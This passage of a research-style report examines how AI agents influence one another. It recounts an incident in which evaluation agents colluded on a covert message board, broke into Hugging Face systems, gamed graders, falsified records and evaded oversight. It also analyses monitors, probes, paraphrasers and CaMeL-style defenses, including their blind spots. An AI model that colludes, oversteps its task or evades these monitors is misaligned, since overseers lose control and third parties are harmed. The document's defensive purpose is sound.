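Peer influence also sometimes prevented harm. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. Wijk and colleagues think the agent that vetoed the email probably took part in the attack.

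Few agents refused, however. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack quickly joined it. Many knew the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

These agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. When OpenAI later tested its models on ExploitGym with the software and system prompt that ChatGPT uses, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A code reviewer in a commercial product might therefore be harder to mislead, but the test measured how often models broke into infrastructure. A reviewer that never does so could still approve a faulty login page because another agent wrote "GO".

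### Could people read the messages?

The messages were compressed English, with underscores in place of spaces. The first on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". It came from an agent whose assigned bug was useless because no other part of the program used the bug's output.

The investigators believe the "zz" was there for sorting, although it looks like part of a code. The tool agents used to read the store listed folders in reverse alphabetical order, so names starting with "zz" came first.

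Anyone can read these words, but they can be hard to understand. The investigators first thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the group's projects, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. They never found out what another agent meant by "bind forge". The agents often understood terse messages at once, perhaps because many were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. They were mostly shortening English, whereas the agents in the GlossoGen experiment built a new system of codes.

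The volume of entries was a bigger obstacle. The investigators received about 1.2 million, and about 87 percent were pieces of files. These pieces look like gibberish because the agents had converted the files into a standard text format and split them across hundreds or thousands of folder names. The investigators decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified.

That left about 63,000 identifiable messages, or one every seven seconds for five days. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take 175 hours, which is feasible for a small team. But understanding a message often required reading the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read it, and many of those were millions of tokens long.

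So the investigators handed most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow too. They made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

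Hugging Face had a similar experience, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). It used AI to help detect the intrusion and reconstruct what had happened, but it first tried leading models, which refused some of the work because of their safety rules.

Volume and jargon therefore had much of the effect that people feared gibberish would have, but the investigators could still reconstruct who had persuaded whom, and why. If the message on the board had been an optimized string instead of "GO", they might have seen an agent change its mind in the transcript without being able to find out why.

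### Any sign of optimized strings or secret codes?

Neither OpenAI nor the investigators describe an agent using an optimized string on another agent. The closest case is in OpenAI's technical report, which mentions that agents sometimes printed "adversarial outputs" to try to trick an automated grader. These were aimed at the grader rather than another agent, and OpenAI doesn't explain what they looked like.

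This is only moderate evidence that there were no such strings. The investigators searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behavior, and using optimized strings was not one of them. About 82,000 entries remained uncategorized, though most were probably more pieces of files. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record, mostly in small and obvious tests.

On the other hand, agents discussed their other tricks very openly in their reasoning. An agent searching for strings to use on its peers would probably have mentioned it there, and an AI agent reading the transcript might well have noticed. A powerful string should also have stood out among the messages with the largest effects.

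There is also little sign of codes meant to keep humans from understanding. The investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from humans, and the clearest examples were misleading descriptions aimed at Hugging Face and written in ordinary English.

Twenty-eight of the decoded files are in a format that a common encryption program produces, and the reason is unclear. The agents may have wanted to keep people from reading them. But they also handled many stolen passwords and worried about impersonation, so they may have been hiding the contents from one another.

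### Nobody was reading the board

OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It has since concluded that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This may be slightly optimistic, because OpenAI used the incident to improve how well its monitors spot this kind of behavior. Still, the conclusion is easy to believe because the agents discussed their plans so openly.

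People had also seen warning signs. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an earlier message board. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to agents exchanging messages through the software store, and decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July for security reasons, which happened to erase the board, but the agents had a new one within days.

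collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes a second case, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's wrote about 18,000 posts on an old German wiki. They shared answers to timed research questions and ways around their restrictions. One agent reported success with a workaround 14 minutes after another posted it. Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on June 21, and the posts almost stopped the next day. The researchers who found the wiki think OpenAI probably intervened.

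These were probably not the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported that they used 3,700 names, so this group may have been larger than the one in July, unless many agents used several names. Fortune (2026) later reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites.

One of the four conditions for undetected steering is that the overseer can't tell it is happening. In July, that condition held without clever concealment, because the people who could have read the messages either weren't reading them or didn't realize how much they mattered.

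### Is gibberish unnecessary?

A skeptic could reasonably conclude that agents have no use for optimized strings, because plain persuasion is easier. Optimized strings are hard to find and often fail on a different model or after rewording. An English sentence takes almost no effort to write, works on many models, and can specify who should do what by when.

The July incident supports this argument. The agents could write and run code, had days to work, and took on ambitious research projects to fool the scorer. They also badly needed one another's help, but as far as anyone knows, they just asked for it rather than using optimized strings.

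The usual reply is that English is only cheaper while nobody blocks it. Suppose that success is worth 1 point to the sender, and that a message works with probability p if it gets through, gets blocked with probability d, and costs c to produce. Its expected value is

p × (1 − d) − c

Suppose English works half the time and costs nothing, while an optimized string works 30 percent of the time and costs 0.1. These numbers are invented, but they show how a filter could change the sender's choice:

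| Filter | Value of English | Value of an optimized string |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Blocks 90% of English persuasion and 20% of strings | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Blocks 90% of both | 0.05 | −0.07 |

So a filter that only looks for suspicious meaning could make optimized strings a better choice than English, though English would still be the better choice if the filter also caught gibberish. The reply is a good argument against relying on the first kind of filter, but it doesn't show that filtering in general would push agents toward gibberish.

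Agents also have other ways to respond to a filter. When OpenAI's repairs erased the first board, the agents switched from files to folder names and kept writing in English. OpenAI had closed a channel rather than blocked particular messages, so the agents had no reason to change how they wrote, and we can't learn much about filters from this case. However, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, which suggests that they would also try to get past a filter on their messages.

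Training could create the same pressure more gradually. OpenAI plans to use reward models more widely to discourage misaligned behavior during reinforcement learning. If such a model penalizes openly pressuring a peer, training will favor ways of pressuring peers that the model doesn't detect. But these agents already write terse English full of jargon, so the first undetected messages would probably be euphemisms, closer to "type 4, as before" than to a string of word fragments.

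## How can this kind of influence be detected?

An engineer who suspects that the coder is steering the reviewer can examine the text of the messages, the reviewer's behavior, the activity inside the models, and patterns across many agents. Unreadable strings are easiest to find in the text because they look unlike anything a person would write. But strange text is often harmless, and finding it doesn't show that it changed the reviewer's verdict.

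### Measuring how strange a text is

The standard measure of strangeness is perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum, over the tokens, of log p(token | the tokens before it))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equal to that of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. A sentence whose tokens each had a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and a string whose tokens each had a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a perplexity of 10,000.

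A filter that flags every string with a perplexity above, say, 100 would catch most gibberish. It needs only a small language model to score the strings, and it works without information about which model a string targets or what the string is supposed to do.

The filter has to score short stretches of text, because averaging over a long file hides a short string. If the 20-token string sits in a 2,000-token file that otherwise has a perplexity of 10, the whole file's perplexity is only 10.7. But scoring the file as a hundred stretches of 20 tokens gives the filter a hundred chances to flag a harmless file by mistake. If each harmless stretch had an independent 1 percent chance of being flagged, the filter would flag 63 percent of harmless files of that length.

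Perplexity filters often make mistakes in software, which contains a lot of legitimate text that looks random. One example is a hash, a string that programmers calculate from a file to check that nobody has changed it. A common type has 64 characters, each with 16 possible values. If the tokenizer splits the hash into pairs of characters, each pair has 256 equally likely values, so the hash has a perplexity of about 256 and the filter flags it. Compressed code and machine-generated file names cause the same problem. A perplexity filter might have flagged more than a million entries on the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, because most of them were encoded pieces of files.

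The company could raise the threshold so that hashes pass, but any optimized string no stranger than a hash would then pass too.

Perplexity also doesn't help detect text that reads normally. Open persuasion scores low, and so does a hidden message in a dull, accurate summary. "Type 4, as before" would score low too, because it is ordinary English. The typos that *RL-ATTACK* produced would raise the score a little, but so would typos made by people. Invisible characters are easier to detect, because a simple program can list them all.

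### A million messages

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the agents in a large company exchange a million messages, 10 of which are harmful. A filter that catches 95 percent of harmful messages will find 9 or 10 of them. If it also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms.

| Harmless messages flagged | False alarms | Harmful messages caught | Chance that a flagged message is harmful |
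|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 or 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 or 10 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 or 10 | 49% |

An engineer who spent one minute on each flagged message would need about 167 hours to review those in the first row, and would probably stop paying attention long before finishing.

A second check with the same accuracy would cut the 10,000 false alarms to 100 while still flagging about 9 of the harmful messages, but only if it made different mistakes from the first. Two filters that react to random-looking text would both flag the hashes.

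The calculation depends heavily on how common the harmful messages are, which depends on where they come from. If the coder came up with a string once, on one difficult task, there may be only a handful to find. If it learned to use a string in training, it will probably do so all the time, which makes the behavior much easier to catch. With 100,000 harmful messages in the million, the same filter would catch 95,000 of them and raise 9,000 false alarms, so 91 percent of its flags would be correct.

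### Models that read for meaning

The company could also have a judge model read the messages and look for signs of a plot. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (November 2026) has some of the best data on how well this works. In its main experiment, groups of three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 of the discussions, some agents had secret instructions to push the group toward the worse option without anyone noticing.

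Two judge models read the public discussion before the vote and estimated whether each agent was secretly coordinating with others. With the threshold set so that 1 percent of innocent discussions raised a false alarm, one judge detected 25 percent of the attempts and the other 10 percent. Two classifiers trained on the agents' messages detected 18 and 20 percent.

The judges may have missed attempts because there was little to find. In 57 percent of the attempts, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote. A classifier trained on labels of which option each message supported caught only 5 percent of the attempts.

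The judges detected colluders far better after the vote, because the vote itself revealed them. Their AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.97. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen guilty case a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In the login page example, a monitor might likewise do much better if it checked the reviewer's verdict along with the messages. This check would come late, but it would still be in time if the page hadn't gone live yet.

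A monitor can also read the reviewer's chain of thought. OpenAI believes its current chain-of-thought monitors would have caught the July agents before they got into Hugging Face, but those agents wrote openly about their plans. A reviewer influenced by an optimized string might approve the page without writing anything unusual, because it may be unable to detect the string's effect on its judgment.

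### Running the reviewer again

The company could test directly whether a message changed the verdict. It would run the reviewer again on the same code with the same instructions, using three versions of the message channel. One contains the original message, another contains no message, and the third contains a rewritten message with the same meaning in different words. The total effect is how much the chance of approval falls without the message. The unexplained effect is how much it falls when the reviewer gets the rewritten message instead, which is the same comparison that separates a private code from an optimized string. A large unexplained effect is evidence that something other than the readable content changed the verdict. These invented approval rates show what the test might find for the faulty login page:

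| Message | Original | No message | Rewritten | Unexplained effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate summary | 10% | 10% | 10% | None |
| Open persuasion | 60% | 10% | 58% | 2 points |
| Optimized string | 90% | 10% | 12% | 78 points |
| Hidden message in word choices | 90% | 10% | 10% | 80 points |
| Private code, rewritten by an outsider | 60% | 10% | 12% | 48 points |
| Private code, translated with a glossary | 60% | 10% | 58% | 2 points |

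Open persuasion has a large total effect but almost no unexplained effect. This is the right result, because the engineer can read the argument and judge it. With the private code, the test may make harmless shorthand look like manipulation, because an outsider who rewrites "type 4, as before" will probably lose its meaning. The engineer would need a glossary to tell shorthand from manipulation.

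Gibberish has no meaning to preserve, so the rewriter would usually delete it. A better control is to replace it with different gibberish of the same length, which shows whether any strange text would have had the same effect on the reviewer. The company also needs to measure how much harmless rewording changes the approval rate. If ordinary rewrites often move it by 10 points, an unexplained effect of 10 points is little evidence of steering.

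### What the test costs

Language models give different answers on different runs, so each version must be run several times. Ten runs of each would be enough to detect the optimized string in the table, since the reviewer would approve about nine times with it and about once without it. Smaller effects require many more runs. If a message raised the approval rate from 10 to 15 percent, the company would need about 680 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

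Ten runs of three versions come to 30 extra reviews per message. At 5 cents a review, testing all one million messages would cost $1.5 million, while testing only the 10,000 that the filter flagged would cost $15,000. So the obvious approach is to run the filter first and test only the messages it flags. The filter and the test also make different mistakes. For example, the filter may flag a hash because it looks like gibberish, but the test would probably show that the hash doesn't change the verdict.

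However, a fluent message would never reach the test this way. Random spot checks could help if the coder sends such messages often. If 10 percent of its messages were harmful, a random sample of 30 would include at least one about 96 percent of the time. But a sample of 10,000 would probably miss them all if only 10 in a million were harmful.

The company also has to prepare for the test by saving a copy of everything the reviewer reads. If the agent does more than give verdicts, the company needs a simulated environment where the agent's actions can do no damage. The test can miss influence that builds up slowly, because removing one message out of a hundred may change nothing.

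Nobody seems to have published a test of this method as a detector. Researchers who study attacks often compare a model's behavior with and without a string, but they already know which string they planted. Rose and colleagues come closest with their definition of collusion, which in its full form requires that an agent would not have taken the harmful action if a message it received had been removed. They then dropped that requirement, because an overseer can't always rerun events, and relied on correlation instead. They could rerun their own committee votes and plan to do so, but nobody yet knows how often the comparison would raise a false alarm.

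### Reading the models' internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that looks for signs of something in a model's activations, the lists of numbers its layers produce. Researchers collect activations from two kinds of example, such as colluding and honest agents, and find the direction that best separates them. The probe then scores new activations z by how far they point in that direction, w:

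score = w · z

The refusal direction that predicted which jailbreak suffixes would transfer is the same sort of thing.

The blackjack experiment was part of NARCBench, a benchmark that Rose and colleagues built to test whether probes can detect collusion. They trained the probes on committee votes, in which two of four agents had secretly agreed on an outcome, then tested them on other tasks without further training. They did this separately for four open-weight models with about 20 to 70 billion parameters.

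| Collusion to detect | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Committee votes on subjects left out of the training | 1.00 |
| Card counting through hidden signals | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Six other kinds of task, including code review | 0.72 to 0.93 |
| Approving work that the agents couldn't check, with no instruction to collude | 0.49 to 0.73 |

The first three rows give the best method's result for each model. The last row covers five methods on a single model, and three of them did no better than guessing.

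So the probes worked on some new tasks, since blackjack is very different from a committee vote. On the code-review task, the closest to the login page, the best method scored 1.00 on two of the models and 0.93 and 0.80 on the other two. But each model had at most six colluding and six honest runs, so these figures are rough.

Across the six kinds of task, the best method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model caught 38 percent of the collusion at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. That is better than the 17 to 23 percent calculated in the other study, but the method still missed most cases. The test also had only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would be a rate of 2.8 percent. That is too few runs to measure a 1 percent rate, or the far lower rates that a million messages would require.

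Choosing a detection method is also hard because a company would have to do it before knowing how its agents might collude. Some methods look for one agent with an unusually high score, or for a gap between the two highest-scoring agents and the rest. Another measures how similar the agents' activations are instead of using the scores. With Qwen3-32B, the similarity method separated the blackjack games perfectly but scored 0.48 on the six other kinds of task, which is no better than guessing.

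### What the probes picked up

The probes may have reached these high scores by detecting secret instructions rather than a decision to collude. In the committee votes, every colluder had secret instructions and no honest agent did.

To check this, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* added agents that received the same secret instructions but refused to follow them. A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method did not distinguish the colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46). Before the vote, at a 1 percent false alarm rate, the NARCBench probe detected 7 percent of the attempts, fewer than either judge model.

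The researchers then trained a better probe, with refusers and other innocent agents as examples not to flag, and it caught 86 percent of the colluders. But when they removed the secret instructions from the agents' context and scored the same messages again, the probe's AUROC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Part of the drop could be because the new activations were unlike any in its training data, but most of the probe's success seems to have come from detecting the instructions.

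They also let agents with identical instructions choose whether to join, and trained another probe to tell those that joined from those that refused. This probe couldn't rely on differences in the instructions. It kept an AUROC of 0.73 after the researchers removed the instructions, so the decision leaves some trace inside the model. But the probe was still a weak alarm, catching at most 45 percent of the attempts.

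A probe that detects secret instructions could still be useful. The researchers point out that it helps precisely when the overseer can't see the instructions, for example because somebody slipped them into an agent's input. If the coder used a private code or a hidden message to tell the reviewer to let the page through, a probe on the reviewer might detect that the reviewer was following an extra instruction. But an optimized string might contain no instruction at all, so the probe might have nothing to find.

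Another approach is to look for the string's effects inside the model that reads it. Melamed, McCabe and Huang used this method to tell optimized prompts from natural ones in small models. Nobody seems to have tried it on a reviewer that reads another agent's messages. Like a perplexity filter, it might also flag hashes and other harmless junk if they have similar internal effects.

The November study also tested agents whose harmful behavior came from training rather than instructions. The researchers trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights and gave every agent the same honest instructions. The better probe distinguished the collusive agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995. At the alarm threshold from the earlier tests, it flagged every group that contained collusive agents, but also 21 percent of the groups with honestly trained agents and 28 percent of those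 with the original model. The probe ranked the groups well, but a company that kept the old threshold would get many false alarms.

Some evidence suggests that the direction the probe found affects the collusion. When the researchers erased it from the colluders' activations as they wrote, the colluders' success rate fell from 41 to 26 percent, while erasing a random direction made almost no difference. But adding the direction to agents that had refused did not make them collude.

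Agents can evade monitors to some extent, and probes caught fewer colluders when the agents knew about the monitoring.

All of these methods require access to the models' activations. A company has this access if it runs open-weight models on its own computers, but if it rents its coder and reviewer over the internet, it would have to rely on the provider to run the probes.

### Turning activity into words

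Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into text, whereas a probe gives a number. The text could help explain why the reviewer approved the page after reading a comment full of word fragments. A probe might indicate that something was wrong, but the text might show the engineer that the reviewer was treating the code as already tested.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey described Anthropic's work on these tools in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team is moving away from trying to explain everything inside a model, which has proven difficult, and toward safety work that can produce results within 18 months. It is having more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools. But the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

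That caution matters because a translation can be wrong and still sound convincing. Optimized strings are particularly hard to translate. If a string works by pushing the reviewer's activity into states that rarely occur with normal text, those states may have no good English description. The engineer might then get a vague or misleading sentence when a simple warning would be more useful.

### Patterns across many messages

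The overseer can see some evidence only by comparing many messages. For example, the coder switched from "Fixed" to "Resolved" at the start of its summaries.

Steganalysis means looking for the statistical traces of a hidden message without trying to decode it. Ghanem (2026) designed a detector based on this idea in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*. The detector uses only messages, tool calls and timing, because it is meant for situations where different companies own the agents and no overseer can look inside all of them.

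It combines five signals. The main one is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = the sum, over all pairs of values, of p(x, y) × log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

X could be the first word of the coder's summary and Y the reviewer's verdict. Suppose the coder starts half its summaries with "Resolved" and half with "Fixed". If the reviewer approves half the time after either word, the mutual information is zero. If it approves 90 percent of the time after "Resolved" and 10 percent after "Fixed", the mutual information is 0.53 bits. That could be a secret signal, or it could mean that the coder writes "Resolved" when a problem was easy and that easy fixes tend to be good.

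The second signal is a gap in approval rates that rarely appears when the authors' names are shuffled. Suppose the reviewer approved 8 of 20 faulty programs from the coder, but only 1 of 20 from other agents. If the author made no difference, randomly reassigning the names would produce a gap this large about 2 percent of the time. Such a gap looks suspicious for one pair of agents, but a company that checked 1,000 pairs would find about 20 of them by chance.

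The other three signals are unusual word frequencies, the timing of messages, and the order and content of tool calls. A classifier combines all five into one score, and the overseer sets the alarm threshold using agents known to be honest. With 1,000 honest cases and a 1 percent false alarm rate, the threshold is the score that only 10 of those cases exceed.

This is a sensible design, but there is no evidence yet of how well it works. Ghanem states that all the detection rates in the paper's tables are "illustrative placeholders" that show what results might look like. The paper's theoretical part is sound and agrees with Cachin's limit on detecting hidden messages. Ghanem expects code review to be harder to monitor than bidding in an auction, because comments and tool calls offer so many places to hide a signal.

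### Who benefits?

An overseer can also ignore the messages and look at who gains from the agents' choices. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, did this with simulated teams that had to cooperate on tasks like assigning software tickets and scheduling hospital patients. Every possible outcome has a score, so the researchers can calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. Then

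coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the suspected group

If the suspects missed out on 1 point each and everyone else missed out on 4, the advantage is 3 points.

The researchers gave two agents a secret channel, without telling them to collude, and compared the results with those of a team that had only a public channel. This version of the comparison test removes a whole channel instead of one message. A judge model, GPT-5.4, also rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

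| Result among 19 models | Secret channel only | Secret channel and instructions to favor the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pair's advantage went up | 11 | 15 |
| Judge's score rose by at least 1 point | 2 | 15 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they get a secret channel, even without instructions. This has weak support, since only 11 of the 19 models showed an increase without instructions. If the channel made no difference, each model would still have about an even chance of showing an increase, and 11 or more would do so about a third of the time. The result with instructions, 15 of 19, is much more convincing because a count that high would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time. The secret channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy.

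The agents' messages often didn't match their actions. The models whose pairs gained the most weren't the ones whose conversations looked the most suspicious, and the correlation between gains and suspicion was slightly negative. Some agents planned to collude and then mostly made ordinary choices. A monitor that only reads messages would flag these agents and could miss others that gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious.

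*Colosseum* is better suited to measuring collusion than to finding it, because the overseer has to know in advance which agents to suspect. Its main results are also changes in scores, so a company can't use them to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tested a way to search for the suspects. It gives each agent a score, tries every possible group, and picks the one that stands out most from the rest:

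(suspects' average score − others' average score) / √(1/number of suspects + 1/number of others)

This method identified exactly the right agents before the vote when it used scores from the better probe. But those scores mostly reflected which agents had received secret instructions, so the method would do much worse with a less obvious signal.

The study also tested its monitors on tasks they weren't built for. A monitor built for committee votes ranked code-review cases almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994, but its false-alarm rate rose from 1 to 2.5 percent. When a monitor built for code reviews was used on committee votes, the rate rose from 1 to 4 percent, which would mean 30,000 extra false alarms per million honest messages. A company can correct this fairly easily by resetting the threshold with honest messages from its own pipeline, without any examples of collusion. But it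 must be sure those messages are honest, which is difficult if the coder learned to collude in training and has done so from the start.

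## How can pipelines be built so that such strings do little harm?

A filter or a probe helps only if it detects a problem. The company can also build the pipeline so that an unreadable string does little damage even when nobody notices it. For example, it can reword messages before they reach the receiving agent, or limit what that agent can do.

### Rewriting messages in transit

If a separate model rewrote every message from the coder before the reviewer read it, an optimized string would rarely survive, because it depends on its exact tokens.

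Rewriting also removes much of what a coder could hide in its wording. If the rewriter chooses between "Fixed" and "Resolved", the coder's choice never reaches the reviewer. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), paraphrasing almost always cut the hidden content to less than 2 bits per answer. At that rate, smuggling out a 128-bit key would take more than 64 answers, but a hidden request for approval needs only one bit. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), rewriting messages between newer agents cut the recovery rate for hidden content from 98.8 to 45 percent, but agents partly adapted to the rewriting and some rewrites changed facts.

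Paraphrasing doesn't block open persuasion, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. If the coder writes that the customer needs the page today, the reviewer will still read about a deadline. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) points out that paraphrasing also preserves any secret signal carried by the meaning, such as which facts the sender chooses to mention.

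The same study found a more worrying side effect. A model had to accept or reject cases based on people's finances, after an aggressive rewriter had tried to disrupt every possible hidden channel. Overall accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points, but the model got just 59 percent of the rejections right, compared with 74 percent of the acceptances, because the rewriting had made bad news such as high expenses vaguer. This bias toward acceptance would be harmful in code review. If a rewriter changes "accepts expired passwords" to "handles older passwords", the reviewer is more likely to approve the faulty page.

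Other measurements of how paraphrasing affects performance on ordinary tasks are mixed. In the 2023 study, it barely affected scores on math problems but lowered them by 8 percent on a test of general chat answers. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) reports fewer failed tasks with paraphrasing, down from 10 to 5 for Haiku, from 45 to 23 for Llama and from 50 to 39 for Gemini. However, 39 of Llama's original 45 failures were refusals, and its wrong answers rose from 6 to 22. Paraphrasing seems to have made Llama attempt more tasks without making it much better at them.

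A rewriter also can't freely reword a program. *DefenseComposer* (2026) describes a defense that altered a file's ID while marking untrusted text. The agent's next step then failed because no file had the new ID. Leaving IDs alone fixed the problem. The rewriter in *INFUSE* (2026) leaves all code, file paths, structured data and numbers unchanged, but an optimized string in a code comment would then reach the reviewer intact. The company could automatically delete comments and rename variables before the review, since neither change usually affects what the program does, but an honest reviewer would lose explanations it might need.

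Removing invisible characters takes much less work. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, replaces control characters and strips several kinds of invisible ones before text reaches the model. Lists of forbidden characters tend to miss some, so allowing only the characters a project needs would be safer. However, some languages, such as Persian, use invisible characters in normal writing.

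The company could also vary the reviewer's prompt, because a search tunes a string to the text around it. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) tested this on four models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and adversarial suffixes succeeded at most 0.2 percent of the time. This is weak evidence, because the suffixes came from earlier research and might have failed on these models anyway.

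### A status field with two bits

A stricter option is to let the coder send only its code and one of four statuses: "ready", "unfinished", "needs tests" or "blocked". A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so the status carries at most two bits, which is too few for gibberish or an argument about deadlines.

A two-bit status field could do little to steer an honest reviewer, but two agents could still use it to collude if they have already agreed that "needs tests" means "let this one through".

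But the code itself remains a channel. If a program has 100 variables and the coder can choose between two equally natural names for each, the names alone can carry 100 bits, or 50 times as much as the status. The comments can carry far more, easily enough for an optimized string.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit what an agent that can take actions learns from untrusted text. A "quarantined" agent reads the text and fills in a form, and the "privileged" agent that can take actions sees only the form. The fields can hold numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, but never free text. Lists of values have to be short, so that nobody can spell out a sentence in numbers.

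The team built agents for shopping, scheduling and fixing bugs this way, and no prompt injection succeeded against any of them. The shopping agent got two numbers for each customer review, including a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly the review supported the product. The bug-fixing agent could learn the file, the line number and the type of bug without reading the bug report.

For the login page, one agent could read the code and answer true or false to "Does it accept expired passwords?", and a second agent could decide whether to approve the page. A string in the code couldn't make the second agent delete files or send emails. But it might make the first agent answer "false", and the second agent would then approve the faulty page. Jacob and colleagues treat misleading input as outside the scope of their defense. This is a serious gap here, because the coder needs only one wrong answer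 in a valid format.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a similar separation to control which tools an agent calls. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and when.
2. An interpreter runs the program.
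3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, a second model with no tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter tags each extracted value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks the tags before every tool call.

A planted instruction, whether in English or gibberish, can fool the second model but can't add a step to the plan.

The protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three agents to send a summary of some job applications to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the third agent. That agent's planning model treated anything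 from the coordinator as trusted, so the agent sent the email as well.

The team's solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into two parts. One holds instructions, which can't include anything from a tool's output. The other holds data, which the receiving agent's planning model never sees. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in one benchmark and how many tasks the agents completed in another, which had no attacks.

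| Model | Attacks, no CaMeL | Attacks, multi-CaMeL | Tasks done, no CaMeL | Tasks done, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 88.4% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0% | 81.2% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0% | 75.9% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 64.3% | 26.8% |

Using CaMeL on each agent separately lowered task success by 21.6 points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by only 3.2 more. Agents often failed because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, so it couldn't add a step that the data made necessary.

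In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), the CaMeL defense cut the success rate of newly generated attacks on GPT-4o mini from 45 to 5 percent, but it also cut the task success rate from 70 to 32.5 percent. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues wrote that CaMeL keeps task performance comparable, which now looks too optimistic.

For the two strongest models in the table, a company using multi-CaMeL would give up 8 to 20 points of task success to stop attacks that hardly ever worked. The defense might still be worthwhile, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and a string optimized against one of those models might succeed more often. Multi-CaMeL should stop that string from changing the plan too.

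However, data can still determine which branch of a plan the agents follow. Any plan for a code review has to include a step like "if the reviewer approves, publish the page; otherwise, send it back". The coder's string only has to affect which of these happens. Multi-CaMeL also assumes a hierarchy in which agents give tasks to the agents below them, so it doesn't cover agents that share memory or communicate as equals, as the OpenAI agents did on their message board in July 2026.

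### Assuming that the string works

Since nobody knows how well a future string might work, the company could assume that it works perfectly and ask how much damage it could do. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a test like this. Whenever an agent read planted text, the researchers replaced its task with that text, so it received the attacker's instruction directly. A system running on Claude Opus 4.7 resisted all 735 attacks with enforced rules about what agents could do, compared with 425 without them. But some of the rules also blocked legitimate actions, so the system completed only 351 tasks under attack, compared with 523 without the rules.

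*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found even greater drawbacks for Progent, a system of rules about which tools an agent may use. Attacks succeeded 4.2 percent of the time, and a new attack designed to get around the rules did no better, though that attack may have been weak. On office tasks, the attacks never succeeded even without Progent, yet the rules cut task success from 56.3 to 28.5 percent. The protected agents also made about 15 times as many calls to language models.

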